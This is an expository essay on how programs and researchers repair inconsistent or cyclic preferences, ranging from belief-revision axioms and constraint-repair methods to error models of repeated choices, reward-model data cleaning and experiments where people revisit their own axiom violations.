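Grüne-Yanoff also proposes two measures of change for cases where each option has a numerical desirability. One counts the options whose numbers change. The other adds up the sizes of the changes, after dividing each number by the average. In his example, a diner prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one, but after trying both menus comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. Suppose the original numbers were 10, 9 and 2. On the first measure, one change is enough, but it could be either raising the Chinese restaurant above 10, which puts it first, or lowering the Afghan one below 2, which puts the Bangladeshi one first. On the second measure, the smallest change is to move the Afghan and Chinese restaurants towards each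 other until they just change places at about 6, which leaves the Bangladeshi one first at 9. If the Bangladeshi restaurant had started at 3, it would have come last on the second measure.

Theorists who use minimal change often add priorities to avoid such ties. Sven Ove Hansson's model of preference revision, which Grüne-Yanoff compares with a rival, includes a set of preferences that should change last, and someone has to decide which preferences belong in it. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* likewise uses more trusted commitments as anchors.

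### Which comparisons to keep

Haret and Wallner (2022), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, apply the methods of AGM to rankings. In their example, a streaming service has a profile of a user that ranks an arthouse film over a biopic and the biopic over a comedy. The user then reports liking the comedy better than the arthouse film. The service must accept the report, so it has to put the comedy above the arthouse film and find a place for the biopic. There are three ways to do this:

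| New ranking | Pairs that change order | Number |
|---|---|---|
| comedy, arthouse film, biopic | arthouse/comedy, biopic/comedy | 2 |
| biopic, comedy, arthouse film | arthouse/comedy, arthouse/biopic | 2 |
| comedy, biopic, arthouse film | all three | 3 |

Minimal change rules out the third ranking but leaves the other two tied. The tie remains under any distance that meets four mild conditions considered by Haret and Wallner: the distance is the same in both directions, does not depend on what the options are called, increases with the number of pairs that change order, and depends only on the parts of the rankings that differ. Swapping the films' names in the right way turns the old ranking into the first row of the table and the second row into the old ranking. Since neither the names nor the direction affects the distance, both rows are equally far from the old ranking.

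The service could keep both rankings as possibilities, but it could not express them as one list of preferences. They share only the preference for comedy over arthouse film, and a list containing just that preference would also allow the excluded third ranking.

Haret and Wallner first adapt six postulates from AGM for rules that may return several rankings. The postulates require, among other things, that the result contains the new information and that nothing in the old ranking is lost when the two don't conflict. A rule that discards the entire old ranking whenever there is a conflict satisfies all six. Rott makes the same criticism of AGM's own revision postulates, which don't limit how many beliefs a person loses when new information contradicts old beliefs.

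For rules that must return a single ranking, they propose four other postulates:

1. The result contains only the new information, comparisons from the old ranking, and whatever follows from these by transitivity.
2. If the new information contradicts itself, the old ranking stays as it was.
3. Only the content of the preferences matters, not how someone has written them down.
4. If revising by one report gives a ranking that already agrees with a second report, revising by both reports at once gives the same ranking.

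The example can be extended by adding a documentary, which the user likes least, to the bottom of the old ranking. The first postulate excludes the order comedy, biopic, arthouse film, documentary, because neither the report nor the old ranking supports putting the comedy above the biopic or the biopic above the arthouse film. The first two postulates together also preserve every old comparison that isn't part of a cycle with the report, so the documentary stays last. That leaves two rankings: comedy, arthouse film, biopic, documentary, and biopic, comedy, arthouse film, documentary.

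The main theorem is that any rule satisfying the four postulates must choose between them as if it had a priority order for the comparisons between neighbours in the old ranking. The rule starts with the new information and all the old comparisons that are in no cycle. It then goes through the comparisons between neighbours in order of priority and adds each one unless this would create a cycle. If arthouse film over biopic has the higher priority, the rule adds it and must then leave out biopic over comedy, so the comedy comes first. If the priorities are reversed, the biopic comes first.

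A service can satisfy all four postulates with any strict priority order over comparisons, whether it ranks them alphabetically by film title or asks the user which are firmer. Haret and Wallner interpret the priorities as intensity, so that the user holds the surviving comparison more strongly. But their theorem guarantees only that some priority order fits the rule's behaviour. Such an order would also fit the alphabetical service's revisions, and an observer who took it for the user's intensities would be wrong.

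They do not claim otherwise. In an earlier paper, *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021), Haret and Wallner write that they want to ensure that "whatever the choice is, it is made in a coherent way". That paper also allows ties in the priority order. When two conflicting comparisons tie, the program drops both. In the three-film example, this would leave the biopic unranked.

The user's report also makes this problem easier than the job candidate's, because the program isn't allowed to change the newest comparison. *From Doyle to AGM* reports that AGM is often criticized for giving new information this priority, because the new information overrides even well-entrenched beliefs and then loses its special status as soon as the person has accepted it. The candidate has three comparisons and no authoritative report, so all three are open to revision.

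### Equally small changes with opposite results

In *Efficient minimal preference change*, Alechina, Liu and Logan measure change by the number of comparisons a person gives up. In their example, Alice ranks apples first, then pears, then oranges, then bananas. She learns that bananas are far healthier than apples, and now prefers bananas to apples.

To accept this she has to give up her old preference for apples over bananas. Deleting that one comparison is not enough, because it also follows from two pairs of others. She prefers apples to pears and pears to bananas, and she prefers apples to oranges and oranges to bananas. She has to break both chains, which takes at least two more deletions. There are three ways to do it with exactly two:

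| Also given up | Ranking with bananas over apples added |
|---|---|
| pears over bananas, oranges over bananas | bananas, apples, pears, oranges |
| apples over pears, apples over oranges | pears, oranges, bananas, apples |
| apples over pears, oranges over bananas | pears, bananas, apples, oranges |

Alechina and colleagues name the first two, and the third also meets their definition of a minimal contraction. The first moves bananas from last place to first, and the second moves apples from first place to last. Either could be a sensible response to the news about health, depending on whether the news improved Alice's opinion of bananas or lowered her opinion of apples, and we can't tell which from her new comparison.

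The number of ties grows with the number of options between bananas and apples. After the change, the two are next to each other, and the pair can go into any gap among the fruits that used to separate them, or above or below all of those fruits. If ten fruits had separated them, there would be eleven equally small repairs.

Alechina and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds one of these repairs. It always deletes the comparisons in which the lower option loses, so for Alice it produces the first row and recommends bananas. They acknowledge that this is "a particular choice" and that the opposite one would have worked just as well. They hold that the choice does not matter for a single change, because the number of deleted comparisons is the same either way. However, the choice does affect which fruit comes out as Alice's favourite.

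Making the smallest change at each step can also delete more preferences than necessary overall. Suppose someone ranks tea over coffee and coffee over water. She first decides that she no longer prefers tea to water, then that she no longer prefers tea to coffee. At the first step the algorithm deletes tea over water and, to stop it from following by transitivity, coffee over water. At the second step it deletes tea over coffee, and she has no preferences left. If she had announced both decisions together, deleting those two preferences would have been enough, and she would still prefer coffee to water. Alechina and colleagues prove that finding the smallest deletion for a whole set of unwanted preferences is NP-hard.

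### Counting statements or counting what they imply

People often state preferences as general rules instead of comparing complete options, and one rule can imply many comparisons. A program can then try to drop as few statements as possible or to lose as few implied comparisons as possible. Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, study both. They use CP-theory, a formal language for preferences that may hold only under certain conditions. Their example has five statements about two abstract variables, which could describe someone planning a holiday:

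- **p1:** The sea is better than the mountains, and this matters more than the accommodation.
- **p2:** If she stays in a hotel, the sea is better than the mountains.
- **p3:** In the mountains, a hotel is better than a campsite.
- **p4:** A campsite is better than a hotel, other things being equal.
- **p5:** The mountains are better than the sea, other things being equal.

The five statements imply nine comparisons among the four possible holidays. Statement p5 conflicts with p1 and p2, and p3 conflicts with p4 in the mountains. A program that drops as few statements as possible can drop either {p3, p5} or {p4, p5}. But p3 implies only one comparison, while p4 implies two, one for the sea and one for the mountains. Dropping {p3, p5} removes three comparisons and dropping {p4, p5} removes four, so a program that drops as few comparisons as possible can only drop {p3, p5}.

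The first repair ranks a campsite above a hotel both by the sea and in the mountains. The second leaves the choice by the sea open and prefers the hotel in the mountains. Counting comparisons breaks the tie by discarding p3 because it is narrow, but a narrow statement may well be the more considered one. Someone who says she likes camping and also wants a hotel in the mountains probably means the second remark as an exception to the first. The natural repair would limit p4 to the seaside, but neither program would find it because both can only drop whole statements. Rauer and colleagues say they are working on methods that alter statements instead of removing them.

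They prove that both problems are NP-complete, even when the program already has the full graph of implied comparisons. Both are at least as hard as the minimum feedback arc set problem from the previous section, because they are identical to it when every statement implies exactly one comparison and no two statements imply the same one. A program cannot just solve that simpler problem and delete the resulting arrows, because this could remove one comparison that p4 implies and leave the other, and then there might be no subset of her statements that matches the remaining arrows.

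Rauer and colleagues tested how far the two aims diverge on randomly generated sets of preferences with three to nine variables. One collection used CP-nets, a simpler language that can't express that one variable matters more than another, and the other used CP-theory. Dropping the fewest statements removed on average 1.06 times as many comparisons as necessary for CP-nets and 1.3 times as many for CP-theory. Losing the fewest comparisons removed 1.61 and 1.56 times as many statements as the other method did. They conclude that dropping the fewest statements is a reasonable compromise.

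One of their larger cases shows how much freedom can remain after the designer has chosen a measure. It has 468 statements that imply 4,024 comparisons. The smallest possible loss is 1,720 comparisons, but repairs that achieve it can drop anywhere from 202 to 428 statements. Several statements can imply the same comparison, so a program can drop some of them without losing any more comparisons. Someone left with 40 statements instead of 266 might not agree that the two repairs were equally small.

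Rauer and colleagues are interested in groups, such as travellers and residents who disagree about where to build an airport. They made their test sets by combining the preferences of three simulated agents, each consistent on its own. But their programs receive only the pooled statements, without information about who made each one, so the two measures would disagree in the same way if one person made all five statements about holidays. The averages are less informative about individuals, because three agents with randomly generated preferences may contradict one another far more than one person contradicts herself. The two cases also differ ethically. A designer could divide the losses fairly among a group's members, which Rauer and colleagues name as a topic for future work, but a single person has no one to share the losses with and needs some other reason for giving up one statement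 instead of another. A later section covers whether her own values can supply that reason.

### Listing the repairs and letting the person choose

If no measure of change can be trusted to choose the repair, a program can show the person every reasonable repair and let her choose. Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues (2003), in *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model*, do this for multicriteria decision aiding, in which a model scores or sorts options by weighting several criteria. The person can make statements one at a time instead of supplying exact weights. She might say that one criterion is at least as important as another, or that a certain firm belongs in the lowest category of risk, and the program turns each statement into a constraint on the weights. When a new statement contradicts the others, the program looks for sets of statements whose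 removal would restore consistency.

They illustrate the search with eight constraints on two unknowns, x₁ and x₂. The first seven are consistent, and the eighth requires 0.6x₁ + x₂ to be at least 55. One obvious repair is to remove constraint 8. To find the others, the program keeps constraint 8 and calculates how high 0.6x₁ + x₂ can go under the first seven. The answer is 52.857, and the constraints that stop it from going higher are 2 and 3:

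0.5x₁ + x₂ ≤ 50 and 1.2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 70

Any repair that keeps constraint 8 must therefore remove at least one of these. The program tries removing each one, checks which constraints then hold the value down, and adds those to the set in turn. It skips any set that contains a repair it has already found.

| Constraints removed | Highest value of 0.6x₁ + x₂ | At least 55? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.348 | no |
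| 3 | 53.225 | no |
| 1, 2 | 70 | yes |
| 2, 3 | 57.180 | yes |
| 3, 4 | 53.5 | no |
| 3, 4, 5 | 54.444 | no |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 55.12 | yes |

The four repairs are therefore {8}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. They differ in size, but each is minimal in the sense that restoring any one of its constraints would bring back the contradiction. A program that minimised the number of removals would have reported only {8}. Mousseau and colleagues list the larger sets because a person may prefer to drop two statements she considers unimportant rather than one she considers important.

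Mousseau and colleagues also show how such a list might help someone think. In an invented conversation that uses data from a bank, a decision maker sorts 39 firms by their risk of failure. The program reports that the latest statement, which puts firm 31 in the second-riskiest category, conflicts with earlier ones. Reconsidering any one of three statements would resolve the conflict: the new one, one that puts firm 1 in the safest category, or one that says a certain criterion is at least as important as another. The decision maker keeps the two older statements and weakens the new one, so that firm 31 may go into either of two categories. The list offered only removals, but it showed where a change was needed. Because the conversation is invented, it does not show that real decision makers would use the list well.

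The designer still makes several choices under this method, including which family of models to use. The bank example uses Electre Tri, which sorts options by comparing them with the limits of each category. The program holds those limits fixed and caps each criterion's weight at 0.49, so that no criterion can outweigh all the others combined. The decision maker cannot remove this cap. Someone who cares about one criterion more than all the others combined could therefore run into a contradiction, and every repair on the list would require her to withdraw something other than the cap.

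The designer also limits the size of the repairs. With a limit of three, {3, 4, 5, 6} would disappear from the list, and with a limit of one, only the advice to withdraw the latest statement would remain. Mousseau and colleagues note that the limit can be raised if the person is not satisfied with any of the proposals, but she would have to suspect that there were others. Some limit is hard to avoid because the full list can be very long. Ten separate three-way cycles have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, minimal repairs, since removing any one of its three comparisons breaks a cycle. Dealing with each contradiction as it arises, as Mousseau and colleagues do, would replace that list with ten questions, each with three possible answers.

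The program also lists the smallest repairs first, on the assumption that people will want to start with the least complex ones. In the example with eight constraints, this order puts withdrawing the newest statement at the top, although the person may have thought about that statement the longest. As an extension, Mousseau and colleagues suggest asking her how confident she is in each statement and looking for small sets in which she has the least confidence. The order would then depend partly on her answers, but the designer would still have to decide whether giving up two doubtful statements is better or worse than giving up one she is fairly sure of.

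## Can the answers themselves show which of them are errors?

Everyone sometimes misreads a question or presses the wrong button. Removing such slips does no harm, because the person never held the preferences being deleted, but removing an answer she meant changes what she values. If a program could tell slips from intended answers, it would matter much less that several repairs are often equally small. The program could correct the slips first, and there might then be nothing left to repair.

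### Asking the same question twice

The obvious way to check whether an answer is an error is to ask the question again. Someone who really prefers one job to another should usually say so both times, while a slip is unlikely to happen twice on the same question. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) uses a statistical model based on this idea, called the true-and-error model. It assumes that each person has a fixed set of true preferences, which may contain a cycle, and that on each question she has some probability, e, of giving the opposite answer by mistake. It also assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely.

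If people answer the same question twice, we can calculate the error rate, e, from the share who change their answer. Someone changes her answer if she makes a mistake exactly one of the two times, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If 18% of people change their answer, then e is 0.1. The equation has a second solution, 0.9, which users of the model exclude by assuming that people make mistakes less than half the time.

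Now suppose people compare three options, X, Y and Z, in pairs, with an error rate of 0.1 on each question. The table gives the chance that someone states the cyclic preferences X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

| True preferences | States the cycle once | States it both times |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y, Y over Z, X over Z (a ranking) | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1% | 0.7% |
| X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X (a cycle) | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% | 53.1% |

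Of 100 people with perfectly consistent preferences, about eight would state this cycle by accident in the first round, but probably at most one would repeat it. Stating a cycle once is therefore only weak evidence that someone has cyclic preferences, but if many people repeat the cycle, that is strong evidence that some of them do.

Birnbaum applied the model to an experiment that David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna published in 2018. They had designed 11 triples of gambles that they expected to produce cycles. Their 100 participants made the three choices in each triple, then ranked the three gambles, and then made the same choices again. In one triple, each gamble had three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

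- **X:** 15, 15 or 3
- **Y:** 10, 10 or 10
- **Z:** 27, 5 or 5

Gamble X has a 2/3 chance of paying more than gamble Y, Y has a 2/3 chance of paying more than gamble Z, and Z has a 5/9 chance of paying more than X. Anyone who always takes the gamble that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Butler and Pogrebna proposed that people choose this way and reported violations of transitivity.

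Their statistical tests relied on the proportion of choices that went to each gamble. Birnbaum objects that such proportions can suggest cycles that nobody has or hide cycles that people do have. Suppose a third of people rank the gambles X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds then choose X over Y, two thirds Y over Z, and two thirds Z over X, although nobody has cyclic preferences. Now suppose a third prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, a third have the reverse preferences, and a third rank the gambles X, Y, Z. The majority choices then fit the ranking X, Y, Z, although two thirds of the people have cyclic preferences.

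Birnbaum's reanalysis confirmed that some participants had cyclic preferences, but most cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one Butler and Pogrebna had predicted. In the triple above, 26 people chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z both times, and nobody repeated the predicted cycle. In two other triples, 12 and 17 people repeated the reverse cycle. After allowing for errors, Birnbaum estimates that 51%, 34% and 38% of participants truly had the reverse cycle in these three triples. The average over all 11 triples was 18%. The reverse cycle fits better with regret theory, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that would make them wish they had chosen the other gamble.

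The 51% figure is the least reliable because the model fits that triple badly. Its estimates imply that about 13 people should have repeated the predicted cycle, but none did. The model also assumes that true preferences stay the same between rounds, but 59 people stated the reverse cycle before the ranking task and only 39 did after it. Ranking the gambles may have changed some people's minds. The model fits the other two triples well, so they are better evidence that a minority of people have cyclic preferences that are not just errors. A program that removed these cycles as noise would overrule choices that some people make reliably.

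When people also say how strongly they prefer each option, a program can compare the cyclic part of their answers with the ordinary variation in them. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) provides statistical tests for this. The job candidate's preference strengths add up to 9 around her cycle instead of 0. If each strength varies at random with a standard deviation of 2 points, the sum has a standard deviation of 2 × √3, or about 3.5, and would rarely be as far from 0 as 9 by chance. But if the standard deviation of each strength is 5 points, that of the sum is about 8.7, and a sum of 9 is unremarkable. She has answered each question only once, so someone would have to ask her again to find out how much her answers vary.

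Repetition can only detect errors that a person makes some of the time. If the candidate has misunderstood the salary in contract C, she will make the same mistake every time, and the true-and-error model will treat the resulting answer as her true preference. A person may also give different answers on different days because she sees good reasons on both sides, in which case neither answer is an error.

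### Moral comparisons on different days

Several researchers have tested how stable people's moral judgments are by asking which of two patients should receive a kidney. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) described each hypothetical patient by eight features, such as years of life to gain, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time.

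On average, people departed from their own usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided. The rates may be higher among people in general. Keswani and colleagues analysed only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks, and these 404 were probably more conscientious than those who dropped out.

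*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier and smaller study of up to ten sessions, had similar results. People changed their answers to controversial comparisons at least 10% of the time, but to uncontroversial ones about 1% of the time or less. In the second of its two experiments, participants also had to confirm their choices, and they changed fewer than 2% of them at that point. Pressing the wrong button therefore explains little of the change between sessions.

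Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are not just random noise. People changed their answers more often on comparisons that were difficult by their own standards, and when they took more features into account. Those who took longer to answer were also slightly less consistent, whereas careless people would presumably answer quickly. But random variation could also produce much of this pattern. If someone sees two patients' claims as nearly equal, a small fluctuation in mood or attention is enough to reverse her choice.

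Interviews give clearer evidence that some changes come from reflection. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that two participants, when asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should matter. Another reconsidered how many hours a patient could work each week and began to treat this as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. A program given only these people's choices might discard their later answers as noise, although they had thought about those the most.

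Keswani and colleagues also looked for gradual changes in how people decide. They fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often that person's models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions increased. The 196 participants who gave the steadiest answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and attending only to what seemed most important, which would make their early answers the better guide to their values. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better. Another 153 people gave unsteady answers and kept changing how much weight they put on each feature. They may have been careless, or they may have judged every case on its own merits.

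The order of someone's answers can help a little. A person who chooses patient A five times and then patient B five times has probably changed her mind, while one who alternates between them is probably undecided. Both have chosen each patient half the time, so a program that only counts answers would treat them alike. But the order doesn't show whether the first person changed her mind because she was tired or because of a good argument. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough and that researchers should also ask people for their reasons.

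### Cleaning the data that train AI systems

Developers of language models face the same problem with millions of comparisons. They often train a reward model, which gives each possible reply a score that predicts how people will judge it, and then train the language model to produce replies with high scores. The standard kind of reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer reply y to reply z depends on the difference between their scores:

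P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Here e is the constant 2.718 (approximately) and r is the score. The formula always gives the reply with the higher score a better chance of winning, so it cannot represent a cycle. If people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. When a cycle is perfectly balanced, the model fits the data best by giving all three replies the same score and predicting each comparison at 50%. Training therefore removes the cycle even if nobody has decided it was an error.

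Some researchers remove contradictions before training. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a method called REPAIR on people's comparisons of summaries. Because 98.4% of sampled sets of five summaries already contained no cycle, the researchers reversed 10% of the answers at random, which lowered the figure to 87.6%. REPAIR ranks the summaries by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and replaces the answers with those the ranking implies. A language model trained on the repaired answers was free of cycles in 95.4% of sets of five, compared with 91.9% for one trained on the corrupted answers. But it agreed with people's judgments 70.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the other model. Repair made the model more consistent but no better at predicting people's judgments, even though a tenth of the answers being repaired were known to be wrong.

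Language models also contradict themselves when they act as judges. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o, then a leading model, compare ten answers to each of a set of programming problems. Its comparisons contained a cycle for 64% of the problems. Their method, GED, combines the comparisons of several judges and then removes a set of arrows with low total weight so that no cycles remain. When three small models judged answers from a larger one, the answers they chose scored an average of 54.87 on five benchmarks without removing cycles and 56.05 after removing them.

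For programming and mathematics, this improvement is reasonable evidence that the removed comparisons included errors. Code either passes its tests or fails, so a cycle among judgments of correctness must contain a mistake. Hu and colleagues also prove that, with enough judges, their method is very likely to recover the true order. The proof assumes that the true order contains no cycles and that each judge is right more often than wrong about every pair in it. These are sensible assumptions about whether code works, but whether a person's values can contain cycles is the question in dispute.

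*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a much larger project, checks comparisons one at a time instead of looking for cycles. It began with 40 million pairs of replies, each labelled with the better one, and kept 26 million. People first verified a small set of labels under a strict protocol, and language models then labelled more pairs using similar examples from that set. A reward model trained on the results checked the remaining pairs. Labels that matched its scores could stay, and language models made the final decision on the rest. A second reward model, trained only on the human-verified labels, provided another check. Both reward models give each reply a single score, so their scores must contradict at least one comparison in any cycle.

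The best standard model in the series scored an average of 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The researchers then reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, which raised the average to 88.6. On the benchmark that records real people's preferences, the score rose from 77.3 to 79.8. If a model predicts people's preferences better after training on the reversed labels, many of the original labels probably did not match what most people prefer.

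The automatic stage, which handled tens of millions of pairs, used only labels that had not come from people, so the program's results are not evidence that it removed slips from anyone's values. The benefits of human checking also depended on the standard the checkers applied. Their work raised the average score by 0.4 points when they had only the conversation and the two replies, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each kind of task, search engines and other tools. Guidelines and fact-checking are a good way to find the correct reply, but they also replace the annotator's own standard with the designer's. If someone had an unusual but settled preference for blunt replies, the program could not distinguish her answers from mistakes.

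In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and build a reward model that can represent cycles. Their General Preference Model gives each reply several numbers instead of one. In the simplest case, each reply is a point on a circle, and the strength of the preference for one reply over another is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a strength of about 0.87. The model converts this strength into a probability of about 70% that the winning reply is preferred.

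The researchers tested the General Preference Model on cycles they built from existing ratings of replies for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The model predicted these comparisons with 100% accuracy, compared with between 50% and 62.9% for Bradley–Terry models. This shows that the model can learn cycles, but not that people have them, because the researchers created these cycles by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next. People do sometimes change criteria in this way, as the job candidate does when she bases her first two comparisons on prestige and her third on pay.

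The General Preference Model also outscored Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, by 82.29 to 74.85 with a small base model and by 91.90 to 90.56 with a larger one. So one project improved its scores by reversing suspect answers, and another by allowing for cycles. The scores don't show whether cycles are errors. RewardBench consists of separate pairs of replies, each with one labelled as better, so it contains no cycles for a model to get right. A model scores well by matching those labels, and a more flexible model may do that for reasons unrelated to cyclic preferences.

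### Opposite values, same choices

Repeated questions and larger datasets reveal more about what people choose, but even complete knowledge of someone's choices would not separate her values from her errors. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They divide an explanation of behaviour into the person's values and a planner, which is the process that turns those values into choices and includes all her biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any values, some planner produces that behaviour from those values.

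Suppose a woman always gives the kidney to the patient with more years of life to gain. At least three explanations fit:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| More years gained | She takes the option she values most |
| Fewer years gained | She takes the option she values least |
| Neither | She follows a fixed habit |

Her values in the first explanation are the opposite of those in the second, where every choice she makes is an error. Yet all three explanations predict the same choice in every possible case, so asking more questions cannot show which one is correct.

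The true-and-error model has the same ambiguity. If we reverse every true preference and replace each error rate e with 1 − e, the model predicts exactly the same data. An 18% rate of changed answers fits both people who make mistakes a tenth of the time and people with the opposite preferences who make mistakes nine tenths of the time. Only the analyst's assumption that error rates are below a half rules out the second possibility.

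Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation fails too, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the planner. Adding two minus signs, one for the values and one for the planner, turns a program for the first explanation into a program for the second, so the two are almost equally simple.

The habit explanation is at least as hard to rule out. Any full explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the habit explanation contains little else. An explanation that correctly described her values and all her biases would also have to divide that behaviour into values and mistakes. It could not be much simpler than the habit explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would probably be more complex. If we prefer simpler explanations, we may therefore favour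 one on which she has no values at all.

They conclude that we need some assumptions about values and errors that behaviour doesn't supply. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, for example that someone who swears after making a chess move regrets the move. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to make a program learn biases from behaviour, and they too needed more than the behaviour itself. In one version, they gave the program some tasks in which it already knew what the simulated person wanted. In the other, they started it from the assumption that the person was close to rational.

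We could also ask the woman what she was trying to do. If she says she wanted to save as many years of life as possible, few people would doubt her. But her statement is another piece of behaviour, and believing it assumes that she knows her own values and reports them honestly. This assumption is reasonable, and it is enough to dismiss the idea that she is trying to waste kidneys.

Cases are harder when several reasonable assumptions lead to different repairs. If the job candidate overlooked the small differences in pay in her first two comparisons, correcting those two answers would put C first, then B, then A. If instead the large difference in pay distracted her from prestige in the third comparison, correcting that answer would put A first. Both are ordinary mistakes, and her three answers are consistent with either.

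### Is there a consistent person underneath?

Even if everyone agreed on which mistakes to correct, the remaining preferences might not be consistent. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden make this objection to behavioural economists in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). Many economists want policies to give people what they prefer, but experiments have found that people's choices depend on irrelevant details. A common solution is to treat the influence of these details as error and try to work out what each person would have chosen without it. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, and argue that it models a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices.

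In a simple example, a cafeteria customer takes either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. The economist asks which he would choose if he had full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues reply that there may be no single answer. The cake may appeal to him more when it is at the front. He need not have any false beliefs or make any error in reasoning, so better information and sharper reasoning need not make his choices consistent. Psychology gives little reason to expect a stable ranking of cake and fruit behind his choices.

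This objection applies more to Hu and colleagues' proof, which assumes a true order without cycles, than to Birnbaum's model, which allows true preferences to be cyclic. A repair algorithm always produces consistent preferences, even from answers chosen by tossing a coin, so the consistency of its output is no evidence that the person had those preferences all along.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended purification in *On the Econ Within* (2016), arguing that it does not require an inner agent. We need no theory of how the mind is built to say that someone chose badly because of a false belief. This is convincing for cases like the misunderstood salary. If the candidate ranked contract C above contract A only because she misread the figure, pointing out the mistake may well change her answer. The argument is less convincing for the cafeteria customer, who has not misread anything.

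Lukas Beck gives a different defence in *The Econ Within or the Econ Above?* (2023). Beck distinguishes reasoning well from structural rationality, which means having attitudes that fit together. On this account, purifying someone's preferences means asking what those preferences would be if the person were structurally rational, without assuming that a rational agent already exists inside the person. This is a better description of what repair algorithms do, but requiring attitudes to fit together doesn't determine which of them should change.

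## What do people do when they are shown their own inconsistencies?

Mousseau and colleagues propose that a program ask the person which of her conflicting answers she wants to change, rather than choosing a repair itself. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, was in a similar position in 1952, when the economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between several gambles and his answers violated an axiom of his own theory. After thinking about it, Savage reversed one of his preferences and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were reasonable and the axiom was wrong.

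Researchers have since asked many other people to judge their own violations. They call a violation a mistake if the person would no longer want to violate the axiom once she understood it and what her choices implied, and intentional if she still would. With the noise models in the previous section, researchers look for errors in the pattern of someone's answers, whereas these experiments rely on her own judgment.

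### Selecting an axiom and then violating it

The most influential of these experiments, Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), took 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, through three stages. In the first, participants saw abstract rules, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles, and decided whether to let each rule make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. For example, someone who selected transitivity and then chose gamble A over B and B over C would automatically receive A rather than C. One decision, picked at random, determined each person's pay, so participants had a reason to select only the rules they wanted to follow.

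In the second stage, participants answered 33 questions about gambles, taken from earlier studies in which people often violated the axioms. In the third, they saw each of their violations next to the rule they had selected. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

The table lists the six axioms, the share of people who selected each one, and what they did when their choices violated it. The last three columns don't add up to 100% because some people changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices and were still inconsistent.

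| Axiom | What it requires | Selected | Violations | Changed choices | Gave up axiom | Left as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The option chosen from three is also chosen when one of the others is gone | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Consistency | The same question gets the same answer | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
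| Branch independence | Replacing a part that two gambles share doesn't change which is better | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing the same third gamble into both doesn't change which is better | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | A gamble with better chances of winning more, whatever the amount, is better | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Across all 468 violations, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and left the inconsistency as it was in 37%. These totals depend heavily on dominance, which accounts for two fifths of the violations because there were four questions about it and nearly everyone got at least one wrong. If every axiom were weighted equally, the share of cases in which people changed their choices would be about 57%, and the share in which they gave up the axiom would be about 7%.

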